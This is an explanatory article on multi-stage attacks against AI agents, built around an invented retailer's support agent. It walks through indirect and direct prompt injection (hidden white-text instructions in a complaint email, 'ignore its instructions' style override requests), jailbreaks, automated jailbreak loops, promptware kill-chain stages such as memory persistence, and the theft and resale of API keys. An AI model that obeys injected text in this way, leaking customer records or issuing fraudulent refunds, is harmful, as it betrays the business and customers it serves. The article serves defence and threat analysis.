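# Multi-stage attacks against AI systems: how credential theft, guardrail circumvention and tool misuse combine, and where defenders can break the chain

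## AI applications, their credentials, their guardrails and their tools

In a multi-stage attack on an AI system, an attacker gains an identity that the system accepts, gets a language model to act outside its limits, and uses the functions connected to that model to reach data, money or other machines. The individual steps are older than the combination. Criminals stole passwords long before language models existed, and the term "prompt injection", for placing instructions in a model's input so that it follows the attacker, dates from 2022. The combination became important when companies connected models to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, because text that misleads such a model can cause a payment as well as a wrong answer.

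A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a mailbox or move money on its own. An AI application is ordinary software built around the model that adds what the model lacks, such as a login page, a store of past conversations, and connections to other systems. Some applications are agents, programs that let the model choose and call functions over several steps. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a combination of a model, instructions, and tools, which are the functions the agent can call. Under the guide's definition, a chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent.

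### How a request passes through the application

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent for customer support. The agent reads the email customers send to a support address, looks up their orders, issues refunds and sends replies. The retailer's employees supervise it from a web console.

An employee logs in to the console and tells the agent to work through the new mail. The retailer's application then assembles a single text for the model. The text begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on what the agent is for and how it should behave. Descriptions of the available tools come next, followed by the employee's request and then the first customer's email. All of this has to fit in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once.

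OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, sets out the rest of the path in five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The application's code runs the function. The application sends the result back to the model, which then produces a final answer or further calls. For an email about a lost parcel, the model might first return a call to look up the order. The code queries the order database and adds the result to the context, and the model returns a second call to issue a refund. The code passes that call to the payment service, a downstream system, meaning one outside the application that acts on what the application sends. A last call sends the customer a reply.

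The model never accesses the database or the payment service directly. It produces a request, and code decides whether and how to carry it out. OpenAI advises developers that if the application already knows the order number, the code should supply it to the refund function rather than have the model fill it in. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security, because no wording in an email can change a value that the model does not fill in.

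Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the model's part in this loop as a formula:

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ )

Here *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, *f* is the model, *p* is the user's request, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the record of earlier actions and their results, and *M*ₜ is the agent's memory, which includes the system prompt and anything saved from earlier sessions. The tilde means the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same input can lead to different actions on different runs. When the agent reads a customer's email from the mailbox, the email becomes part of *Tr* and affects every later action in the task.

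### Where the credentials sit

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a token, a session or an API key (a secret string that one program presents to another). The retailer's application relies on credentials at three points along the path.

After login, the employee's browser stores a session token and sends it with every request, so the employee does not have to type the password again. The application treats anyone who presents that token as the employee. A thief who copies it can therefore give the agent orders.

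The application holds an API key for the model provider, which charges the key's account for usage. Someone who steals the key can run models at the retailer's expense, an attack called LLMjacking, but the key alone does not give them access to the retailer's mailbox or order records.

The agent's own tokens, for the mailbox, the order database and the payment service, are at the far end. They belong to a machine identity, an account that software uses and no person logs in to. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a token for the company's source code.

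The model doesn't need to see any of these secrets to call a tool, because the code attaches the right token when it runs the call. Careless designs expose them to the model anyway. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of system prompts for certain pairs of models and datasets, so anyone who can converse with a model may be able to obtain a key pasted into its system prompt. It is even harder to keep secrets from agents that run commands on the computer where those secrets are stored. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code runs a set of read-only commands without asking the user. In the default manual mode, it makes exceptions for a form of the process-listing command that prints environment variables, where keys are often kept, and for Windows network paths, which can send the user's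 Windows credentials to the host specified in the path.

The user and the agent are separate identities, and they rarely have the same rights. Siu and colleagues represent this with a permission graph *R*, a set of pairs that defines which party may access which resource. In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. *R* contains the pair (agent, HR database) but not (user, HR database). If the agent runs the query, it becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Every customer of the invented retailer is in a similar position to the employee, because they can't query the order database but can send messages to a program that can.

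### Guardrails and permissions

A guardrail is a measure meant to stop a model from producing or doing something. One kind is training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer trains it further on examples and human ratings so that it refuses certain requests. Another is the system prompt, which can, for example, tell the model to discuss only orders and returns. A third is filters, which run in separate code before or after the model. OpenAI lists classifiers that flag off-topic or unsafe input, a check for personal information in the output, moderation of abusive content, and fixed rules such as length limits and blocklists.

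OpenAI's guide illustrates these filters with a diagram of a case close to the retailer's. A user tells an agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 to his account. The refund function runs only if the filters rate the message safe. The diagram shows no other check that would stop the payment if that rating were wrong. The guide also recommends combining guardrails with authentication, authorization and strict access controls.

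A permission is what the surrounding system lets an identity do, whatever the model decides. In Claude Code, for example, users can write instructions for the model in a project file and set rules that allow a tool, require approval for it or deny it. The instructions affect what the model attempts. Anthropic states that the rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", so they determine whether an attempted tool call can proceed. A rule that denies a whole tool also removes it from the model's context.

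Rules of this kind vary in strength. Anthropic warns that a rule that blocks a command by matching its text will miss the same command written another way. It directs users who need a firm limit on files or network access to a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs. Teaching material from UT Austin similarly distinguishes approval, where an action pauses for a human decision, from a boundary, which the operating system enforces even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

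If an agent declines to send one customer's address to another, the address is safe on that occasion. But the refusal is model output, which depends on all the text in the context window, some of which the attacker may have written. An access control compares an identity with a rule, so the wording of the request doesn't affect the result. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, judging whether an action is authorized requires knowing which sources are currently authenticated and what the permission graph allows, and neither is an input of *f*. Developers can describe both in the prompt, but the description is then more text, which the rest of the prompt may outweigh.

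Filters run outside the model, but the same objection applies because they too judge wording. NIST notes that detection systems are also open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out a simpler weakness of blocklists in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*: an attacker can rephrase a forbidden sentence in endless ways. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who can influence the model has direct access to its tools, and then to ask what the worst outcome would be.

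Permissions also have a weakness, which is that they do not consider purpose. A payment service that lets the agent refund any order will process fraudulent refunds as well as legitimate ones. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a file, which may be routine cleanup or sabotage depending on who gave it and why. Guardrails can take such circumstances into account, though unreliably, so they are worth keeping, but they should not be relied on to enforce a limit that a fixed rule could express.

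### The retailer's support agent in full

The invented retailer has built its agent in an ordinary way, with some care and some shortcuts. Five kinds of party matter to it:

- Support employees log in to the console with a password and a one-time code. They can instruct the agent and approve large refunds.
- An administrator can also edit the system prompt and the tool settings.
- The application holds an API key for the model provider.
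- The agent has a machine identity with three long-lived tokens, for the mailbox, the order database and the payment service.
- Customers have no account in the support system, and neither do strangers. Anyone can write to the support address.

The agent's guardrails are the model's safety training, a system prompt, a filter that scores incoming email for signs of manipulation, and another that checks outgoing replies for card numbers. The system prompt contains instructions to grant refunds only when the order record supports the claim and to discuss an order only with the customer who placed it.

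| Tool | Credential the code uses | What the surrounding system permits |
|---|---|---|
| Read email | Mailbox token | Read every message in the support mailbox |
| Query orders | Database token | Read any customer's orders and contact details, change nothing |
| Issue refund | Payment token | Refund any order up to the price paid, to the original card or as store credit sent to an email address. Above $200, an employee must approve |
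| Send reply | Mailbox token | Send from the support address to any recipient |

The $200 limit is a permission because the payment service enforces it, and no email can change it. The rule about discussing an order only with its own customer is a guardrail because it exists only in the system prompt. The database and the mail server allow the agent to read any order and send it to anyone. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang et al., 2026) lists such permissions, which are broader or last longer than the task requires, among the reasons why a small deviation by a model can lead to a large loss.

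### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection works because everything in the context window reaches the model as one stream of text. Databases once had a similar problem. Text typed into a web form could run as a command, and programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far and has no built-in division between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to give trusted instructions more weight. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and researchers have tested it mainly on models outside deployed agents.

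In **indirect prompt injection**, the attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads while doing a task. For example, a stranger sends the retailer a complaint about a late parcel and adds a paragraph telling the agent to send him the details of recent orders. The paragraph is in white text on a white background, so the employee who started the task never sees it. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes a similar result, in which a data-lookup agent sends out raw customer records instead of a summary.

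A cooking assistant should follow the oven temperature in a recipe, so an outside instruction is not in itself an attack. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as indirect injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. This definition handles the clear cases but misses one in their own paper, in which a recipe page names the payment card to use for the ingredients. They consider this a violation because only the user should choose the card, but buying the ingredients serves the task, so the action does not meet their formal condition. The retailer's agent faces the same difficulty every day. An email asking for a refund is a proper reason to consider one, but a line in it saying where to send the store credit is still an instruction from an unauthenticated source.

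In **direct prompt injection**, the attacker enters the instructions as the user. For example, someone logged in to the retailer's console might tell the agent to ignore its developer's instructions and grant a refund that the order record does not support. This person may be a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen an employee's session.

A **jailbreak** is input that gets a model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent. For example, the model might decline when the same person asks the support agent to write a fake bank notice for stealing passwords, but comply when he presents the request as a scene in a play.

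People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, but injection concerns whose instructions the model follows, and jailbreaking concerns which of its limits fails. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. He also faulted an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* for treating one as a subset of the other. A single message can do both. NIST describes indirect injections that carry a jailbreak, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats injection as how the attacker gets in and jailbreaking as a separate step that follows.

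Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests for weapons recipes and fake bank notices, but a refund is harmless in itself, and the retailer's agent issues refunds all day. Siu and colleagues observe that an agent that withstands jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to direct injection. The retailer therefore can't learn much from good jailbreak test results about whether an attacker could get the agent to issue an improper refund.

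### Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI

In all the examples so far, an AI system is the target. Criminals also use AI to attack other targets, as when a fraudster has a chatbot draft letters to pensioners. No AI system is attacked in that case, and the usual defences against fraud apply. Xu and colleagues divide their survey the same way, into threats to agents and the use of agents in attack and defence.

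NIST describes an automated jailbreaking method that uses three models. An attacker model writes a candidate jailbreak, a target model responds, and a judge model rates whether the response is harmful. The attacker model uses the rating to write a better candidate, and the loop repeats without a human refining the wording. The method needs only the ability to send queries to each model, and the prompts it finds may also work on other companies' models. Security teams run such loops to find weaknesses before release, and criminals can use them to reduce the effort each attempt takes.

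## What joins separate compromises into one campaign

Suppose the retailer's security staff notice three things in the same month. Someone used an employee's session in the middle of the night, a complaint in the support mailbox contained hidden instructions, and the payment service sent store credit to an address nobody recognises. These incidents could be unrelated, but they are one campaign if a single actor was working toward a single goal and the later steps used what the earlier ones had gained. Each step is then a stage, and an investigator describing it has to know what the attacker needed beforehand and what they had afterwards.

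Descriptions of this kind are older than language models. The ones for AI systems borrow heavily from a 2011 paper by three employees of Lockheed Martin, the US defence contractor.

### The intrusion kill chain

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides a break-in into seven stages. It calls the sequence a "kill chain", a US military term for the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike. The paper focuses on well-funded groups that spent years trying to get into the same networks.

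1. Reconnaissance: the attacker chooses a target and collects information, such as email addresses from a conference website.
2. Weaponization: he packs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, into a file together with a remote-control program.
3. Delivery: he gets the file to the target. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's responders mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
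4. Exploitation: his code runs, either through the flaw or because he has tricked a user into starting it.
5. Installation: the remote-control program settles on the machine and keeps his access open.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts his server, and he can now direct it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: he takes data, damages it or moves on to other machines.

Hutchins and colleagues complained that companies usually responded only after a break-in had succeeded, and treated it as the result of one fixable flaw. They wanted defenders to have measures at every stage of an attack, so they drew up a table matching the stages with six kinds of action: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for instance, monitoring software on the machine can detect the attack and a patch can deny it.

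Their illustration follows one group through three attempts. In December the defenders block the delivery, examine it, and discover an exploit they hadn't seen before. In March the attackers change their packaging and delivery, which makes the earlier defences at those stages useless, but they reuse the exploit and the attempt fails. By June the defenders have measures in place from weaponization to command and control. The attackers lose because they reuse parts of their operation, since replacing every part each time is expensive.

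Lockheed Martin's analysts also used reuse to recognise a campaign. In SANS's *Security Intelligence Defining APT Campaigns*, a member of the team explains that each of the kill chain's seven phases leaves identifying details, such as the address of the attacker's server. The team defined a campaign as a series of whole intrusions that such details linked to one group. The retailer's staff instead need to know whether one step supplied what the next one needed. The kill chain helps with that too, because its phases follow a fixed order. An analyst who finds a machine contacting an attacker's server can assume that delivery and exploitation have already happened, and can look for evidence of them.

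The chain fits a stolen login less well. Its stages describe an attacker who brings his own program, but someone with a valid password needs no exploit and may install nothing. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) reports that in 2011 an intruder used legitimate credentials at Lockheed Martin, and staff at first took him for a new colleague. The company's director of cybersecurity said they almost missed the intrusion.

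### MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacks on computer networks. Its *ATLAS* (2026) is the equivalent for AI systems. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, which are aims an attacker may have, such as persistence, credential access or exfiltration (moving data out to a place the attacker controls). Each tactic has techniques, which are methods for achieving it. An attack need not use every tactic or follow a set order, so credential theft can happen at any point.

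ATLAS dates from 2020, and its early entries mostly concern models that classify or predict. MITRE added many techniques for attacking AI agents in autumn 2025. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 of these techniques and sub-techniques. Several techniques listed in the catalogue's change log, MITRE's *Updates* (2025), could be steps in one attack on the retailer. The attacker would discover the agent's configuration, including its tool definitions, and take credentials from that configuration. He would collect data through the agent's tools and send it out by having the agent call another tool.

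In late October 2025 MITRE added lateral movement, the spread from a first account, agent or machine to others, as a tactic of its own. MITRE notes that agents make valuable targets here because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. The additions of 2026 include:

- taking over an agent that runs on a user's own computer (March)
- stealing the browser cookie that keeps a user logged in to an AI service (June)
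- publishing poisoned tools for other people's agents to install (July).

MITRE also grades each technique's maturity. It grades the poisoned tools "realized", meaning attackers have used them in real incidents, and the other two techniques "demonstrated". The division between its two catalogues is becoming less clear because ATT&CK has added AI-focused techniques of its own, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records.

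A catalogue gives defenders common names for attack steps, but someone still has to work out how the steps fit together in a particular attack. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. Its analysts matched attack patterns to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the techniques as a flow, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on.

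### The promptware kill chain

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, the security researchers Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman, Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi went back to a sequence of stages. They use "promptware" to mean text, image or sound input that makes an AI application do harm with the application's own permissions. They regard it as a new kind of malware and divide its attacks into seven stages.

Initial access comes when the attacker's text enters the context window through direct or indirect prompt injection. Next is privilege escalation, which here means jailbreaking. In reconnaissance, the injected text gets the model to reveal which data, services and tools it can reach. Persistence keeps the attack going after the session ends, for example through an instruction saved in the agent's long-term memory. In command and control, the agent regularly fetches new instructions from a place the attacker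 can edit. Lateral movement spreads the attack to other users, applications or devices, and actions on objective are the theft, payment or damage that the attacker wanted.

Reconnaissance was the first stage of the 2011 kill chain, but it is the third stage of the promptware kill chain. An attacker who emails an unknown agent may not know what the agent is connected to, but *The Promptware Kill Chain* points out that the model can work this out for the attacker from its own context.

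*The Promptware Kill Chain* does not treat every stage as necessary. Command and control is optional, and it relies on persistence because the instruction to fetch new orders has to stay in place. Reconnaissance depends on a successful injection and jailbreak. The jailbreak is unnecessary if the injected text asks for something the model would do anyway, which for the retailer's agent includes looking up an order. An earlier version of the paper had only five stages, with command and control as a form of persistence and no reconnaissance. That version also allows for attackers skipping stages, merging them or carrying out several at once. The sequence is therefore looser than Lockheed Martin's, and finding one stage doesn't prove that all the earlier ones took place.

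### The 36 cases

To test the model, the researchers reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which stages each one contained. The paper reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in its abstract but at least 15 in its introduction, and its table of cases lists 22. The figure of 15 matches the number of such cases from 2025 and January 2026 alone.

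| Period | Cases | With four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 | 17 | 13 |
| January 2026 | 4 | 2 |

Attacks got longer after 2023, although the comparison rests on only three cases from that year. Whether they have kept getting longer since 2024 is less certain. The share with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in 2025 and January 2026 combined, but three fewer long attacks in the later period would have erased the difference. Persistence changed little, appearing in 6 of 12 cases in 2024 and 12 of 21 in the later period. Lateral movement rose from no cases in 2023 to 3 of 12 in 2024 and 8 of 21 in the later period. *The Promptware Kill Chain* calls both standard components of such campaigns. That description is fair for persistence, but most of the recent cases have no lateral movement.

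No case has more than five of the seven stages. Reconnaissance appears once, and command and control through prompts appears twice. In several other cases, attackers instead gained remote control by having the agent run their code and then installing conventional malware. Those two stages of the model are therefore more a forecast than a description of past attacks.

Most of the entries are also demonstrations by security researchers, published as papers, conference talks or company blog posts. Researchers have good reason to show as complete an attack as they can, but a criminal who can get the money in two steps has no reason to add a third. The review is therefore good evidence that long attacks work against products people use, but weak evidence of how often criminals carry them out. Changes in the products probably also explain part of the growth. An attacker can't persist in an assistant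 without memory or spread from one without connections, and the paper relates the change in targets and outcomes to the permissions that applications gained over these years.

### Stolen logins and the meaning of privilege

The promptware chain starts when the attacker's text reaches the context window. That is the right place to start for a stranger who emails the retailer. But if someone copies an employee's session token and types instructions into the console, the typing counts as direct prompt injection, and the chain has no stage for the theft that made it possible. If the attacker instead copies the agent's payment token and calls the payment service directly, no AI model takes part, and the chain doesn't cover the attack at all.

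This is reasonable for a paper about malware made of prompts, but it limits how a company can use the model. *The Promptware Kill Chain* advises defenders to assume that initial access will occur and to break the chain at a later stage. That is sound advice about prompt injection, which no one can reliably prevent, but it would be too pessimistic for logins, because a company can do a good deal to make sessions harder to steal or less useful to a thief. One of the paper's own examples, a trading agent's loss of about $105,000 in cryptocurrency, began when an attacker got into the agent's dashboard. Attackers also steal credentials in the last stage of the chain, and a key taken from a coding assistant may let them start another attack elsewhere.

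ATLAS covers both kinds of theft. In its entry on session cookies, MITRE notes that an attacker with a stolen cookie can get into chat interfaces, agents and customer support platforms without the password or the one-time code.

The term "privilege escalation" is harder to defend for jailbreaking because, as *The Promptware Kill Chain* concedes, a language model has no user accounts or administrator rights in the usual sense. The researchers use "privilege" to mean the model's willingness to use abilities that its training leads it to withhold. They liken a jailbreak to moving from a standard user account to an administrator's, since it unlocks everything the model is able to do.

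For MITRE, however, privilege escalation means gaining "higher-level permissions", and a jailbreak usually grants none. After a jailbreak, the retailer's agent still holds the same three tokens, and the payment service still requires an employee's approval above $200. If any step raises the attacker's privileges, it is the injection, which lets a stranger who could previously only send mail cause tool calls that carry the agent's tokens. MITRE's entry on agents that run on a user's computer supports this reading by stating that whoever controls such an agent's behaviour effectively has the agent's level of access.

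The label does suit some of the techniques the researchers put under it. Developers of some assistants limit how many agents can run in one step while untrusted text is in the context. Attackers have bypassed this limit with text that takes effect in a later step, once a trigger occurs. In those cases the attacker gets the assistant to take an action that the application's code, not just the model, would have blocked, which is close to the term's ordinary meaning.

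The researchers attribute an attack's severity to the application's tools, the scope of its permissions and how much it does without human confirmation. A company that took the name literally might concentrate on the model's refusals and neglect the application's permissions.

### Identities, influence and tools

All of these attacks, including those that begin with a login, can be described more simply by the identities, influence over a model and reachable tools that the attacker has at any moment. His identities are the accounts whose credentials he can present. His influence is how much, and for how long, his text can steer the model. A tool is reachable if he can get it to run, either by presenting a credential himself or by steering a model whose application will supply one. Every stage before the last expands at least one of the three, and in the last stage he uses them to achieve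 his goal.

| Stage | What the attacker needs first | What it enlarges |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a login | A way to reach the person or device that holds it | Identities |
| Prompt injection | A channel that the model reads | Influence |
| Jailbreaking | Text in the context window | Influence, over requests the model would refuse |
| Reconnaissance | A model that acts on his text | Tools, because he learns what he can aim at |
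| Persistence | A memory or data store that the agent reads again | Influence, which now outlasts the session |
| Command and control | Lasting text and an agent that can fetch outside content | Influence, which he can now redirect |
| Lateral movement | A connection to another user, agent or machine | Any of the three |
| Action on objective | Enough reach for the goal | Nothing further |

The reconnaissance row fits this description least well. Reconnaissance gives the attacker knowledge, which counts as reach only because he can't use a tool he doesn't know exists. Analysts who want to compare incidents in detail will also still need ATLAS's names, because this description is too coarse for that.

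This approach has the advantage of allowing the steps of an attack to happen in any order, since what the attacker can do next depends on what he already has, however he got it. It also shows where an attack gets stuck. For instance, a thief who has only the retailer's API key for the model provider cannot reach the support agent's tools, and someone who fully controls a chatbot that has no tools can get only text out of it.

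### Two routes through the retailer's agent

Imagine an attacker who wants store credit worth far more than the $200 approval limit.

An attacker might begin by stealing an identity, using malicious software on a support employee's laptop to copy the session token from the browser. The token already gives him the power to approve large refunds. He then gains influence over the agent by typing instructions to it, and gets it to ignore the system prompt's rule that the order record must support a refund. The agent looks up expensive orders and requests refunds as store credit to his address. The payment service requires an employee's approval, which he gives. The filter that scores incoming email does not stop him because he has sent no email.

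The attacker could also start without an identity. He writes to the support address, and hidden text in his complaint gets past the filter. He can now influence the agent and, through it, four tools. This is enough to get small refunds, but an employee must approve large ones. He therefore uses the hidden text to make the agent email an employee from the support address, with a link to a copy of the console's login page. The email goes through because the mail server permits any recipient and the outgoing filter checks only for card numbers. The employee sees a message from the company's own address and enters the password and one-time code. The attacker immediately submits both to the real console and receives a session. With the employee's identity, he approves the large refunds himself.

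Both cases involve the same store credit and the same misused session, which the security staff will probably find first. Under the 2011 chain, they could have worked backwards from the session through a known series of stages. Here they cannot tell from the session whether the attacker had already manipulated the agent, so they need to read the login records, the mailbox and the agent's record of tool calls. If they end the session and reset the employee's password but leave the complaint in place, the agent may read it again and send the same link to someone else.

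## Identity compromise and the controls on stolen credentials

An attacker who breaks into the retailer's systems might steal the application's key for the model provider, an employee's session, or one of the agent's own tokens. Each gives different access, and a control that makes one useless to the attacker may have no effect on the others, even though an incident report would probably call any of them "a stolen credential".

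### What each theft gives the thief

With a stolen key for a model provider, the thief can run models for free and under someone else's name. The provider bills the retailer and may suspend the retailer's account if the thief breaks its rules. MONST3R-AI, a tool for sale on a restricted criminal forum, depends on both advantages. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026), the buyer pastes stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys into a panel, sets a budget and chooses targets. An agent then scans those targets for weaknesses while the owners of the keys pay. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight, the security company tracking these forums, could not verify that number.

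Help Net Security's claim that this arrangement sidesteps the provider's safety training is doubtful, because a stolen key gives access to the same trained model as a paid one. The buyer does avoid the penalty, because a provider that notices the scans will ban the victim's account, and the buyer can switch to another key.

Someone who steals a user's session with an assistant can use the assistant as that user, without logging in. If the assistant has no tools, the thief gets past conversations and whatever the user pasted into them. If it has tools for mail and shared files, the thief can tell it to search them. eSentire, a security company, warns that once a business has integrated AI into its operations, a stolen account can become "a remote control for an entire ecosystem". The thief still has to work through the model, so its guardrails apply and the thief's instructions appear in any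 log the application keeps.

An attacker who steals an agent's own tokens can reach the downstream systems directly, without going through the model. In August 2025 attackers began stealing such tokens from Salesloft, a sales software company whose product Drift is a chatbot for company websites. Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift held the tokens for these connections, which used OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another without knowing the user's password. Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026) reports that attackers using the name ShinyHunters compromised the tokens and reached customers' Salesforce data through authorized sessions, which sign-in monitoring did not flag.

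The attackers presented the Drift chatbot's tokens to Salesforce and didn't need to talk to the chatbot, so no system prompt could have stopped them. By June 2026, attackers using the same name had also compromised tokens at two other vendors, Gainsight and Klue. Because one vendor can hold tokens for many customers, researchers at the security company ZeroFox expect criminals to charge more for access to vendors.

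Similarly, a thief with the retailer's payment token could request refunds with no order record to support them, but refunds above $200 would still need an employee's approval.

### How credentials get out

Developers lose many keys by publishing them. A program needs its key to run, and the quickest way to supply one is to write it into the code or a settings file, which may then go online. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a group that collected AI keys from public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' security alerts. Attackers also search systematically for settings files that companies have left exposed online, according to AppSec Adventures' *LLMjacking* (2026), which summarises an article by the security company Kaspersky. A key that has been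 deleted from the file still works until someone revokes it at the provider, as menow.fr's *Des accès à l'IA volés puis revendus* notes.

An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens from a computer and sends them to its operator. ETN's *Rikolliset myyvät pääsyä kaupallisiin kielimalleihin* reports that one operation, which the security company Check Point tracks as Zerofot, collected nearly 3,000 working API keys and logins from more than 1,700 machines in about seven weeks.

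Infostealers traditionally searched the browser. Newer versions also read the configuration files of AI development tools, where paid API keys are often stored in plain text, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. Plain-text storage is convenient because it lets a coding agent read its key at startup without asking the user for a password, but malware running under the same user account can usually read the same file.

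Criminals have also begun to collect credentials with their own agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, describes a system called Recon, which combined automated scanning with a store of stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the operators had left a directory on their server open to view. Shortly after Google detected it, the directory became a working dashboard for organizing, checking and managing more than 23,800 secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services.

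That figure counts secrets rather than victims and may include keys that no longer worked, whereas Check Point's smaller figure counts only working ones. The checking probably matters more than the total, because a criminal who knows which keys work can use or sell them before their owners notice. The Google researchers see Recon as a sign that criminals are moving from malware that waits on infected computers to agents that search for weak servers. They say they have not yet seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets.

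### Why a gateway multiplies the loss

An AI gateway is a server that sits between a company's applications and its model providers. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, provides one interface to many models. The gateway holds the provider keys, and each application holds only a key for the gateway. This helps security because there are fewer copies of the provider keys to lose, and staff can cancel one application's access without affecting the rest.

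Suppose a company has twenty applications and uses four providers. If each application has its own keys, a thief who breaks into one gets only that application's keys. If the applications share a gateway instead, a thief who breaks into it gets the keys for all four providers, and may also be able to read the prompts and answers of all twenty applications as they pass through. Brandefense, a security company, says gateways are valuable to attackers because of the information they hold rather than what they can execute.

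Some gateways also have cloud permissions. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes a machine that ran LiteLLM and had access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. Attackers took it over to mine cryptocurrency, which they could have done on any server, so the case is evidence that intruders reach gateways but not that these intruders understood what they had found. Other attackers do look for gateways, and Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that they may exploit flaws in this kind of routing software to gain more privileges.

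### LLMjacking from the stolen key to the bill

*The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), from the cloud security company Sysdig, lists motives that range from free personal use to selling access to people who are banned by providers or are in sanctioned countries. A case from FortiGuard Labs, the research team of the security company Fortinet, shows how the attack works in Amazon's cloud, AWS. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* and Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims* summarise the case.

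1. The attacker starts with a leaked access key that has administrator rights. Keys of this type are for programs, and they work until someone cancels them.
2. He creates a new user in the victim's account. If the company finds and cancels the leaked key, the new user can still give him a way in, so this step provides persistence.
3. He subscribes to expensive models through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for other companies' software. The victim's existing account with Amazon covers the payment.
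4. He runs the models, and the charges go to the victim.

In some cases the attacker also creates API keys that work only for Bedrock. The attacker can sell these keys without giving up control of the whole account. The victim then has to find and revoke them as well.

The first three steps don't involve the model. They are ordinary administrative actions that the attacker can take because the leaked key allows everything. An attacker with only a provider key would have to start at the fourth step, with whatever models that key already covered.

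Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated a more ambitious case, which ITmedia describes. An intruder entered a company's Google Cloud environment using a GitHub access token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder switched on Google's AI services, installed a gateway and opened it to the internet, and also created a machine identity with editing rights and exported its key. The intruder then searched the company's database tables for more API keys, ran an AI system on the company's own data, and requested a larger quota of graphics processors. The victim lost money, data and further credentials through one token that wasn't a key to any model.

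Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Markovic reports charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million before the attackers lost access.

### The trade in AI access

The person who steals a key often isn't the one who uses it. Markovic describes one group that breaks in and another that runs an "LLM Mixer", a service that pools stolen access and sells it to subscribers. One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. The Google researchers believe the service can profit at that price only with stolen keys.

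A low price is weak evidence of theft, because there are other ways to get cheap access. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, from Okta, which sells login software, describes discounts of up to 90% and attributes them to fake sign-ups as well as hijacked accounts. The evidence of theft is more direct for Jet Night. One of its suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

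The average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026, according to Google figures in Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. The number of sellers also grew, which would normally lower prices, so demand probably grew faster than supply. The mix of accounts for sale may also have shifted toward expensive ones, which would raise the average. ITmedia lists coding products such as Cursor Pro and Devin among the accounts buyers want most. Buyers may not have paid the advertised prices.

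### Limiting when, where and for what a token works

Most API keys and tokens are bearer credentials, which a system accepts from anyone who presents them. According to Biometric Update, NIST warns that a fixed API key or a long-lived bearer token does not prove who is using it. NIST recommends issuing credentials to AI agents dynamically, restricting them to the intended recipient, and keeping them valid only as long as the agent needs them.

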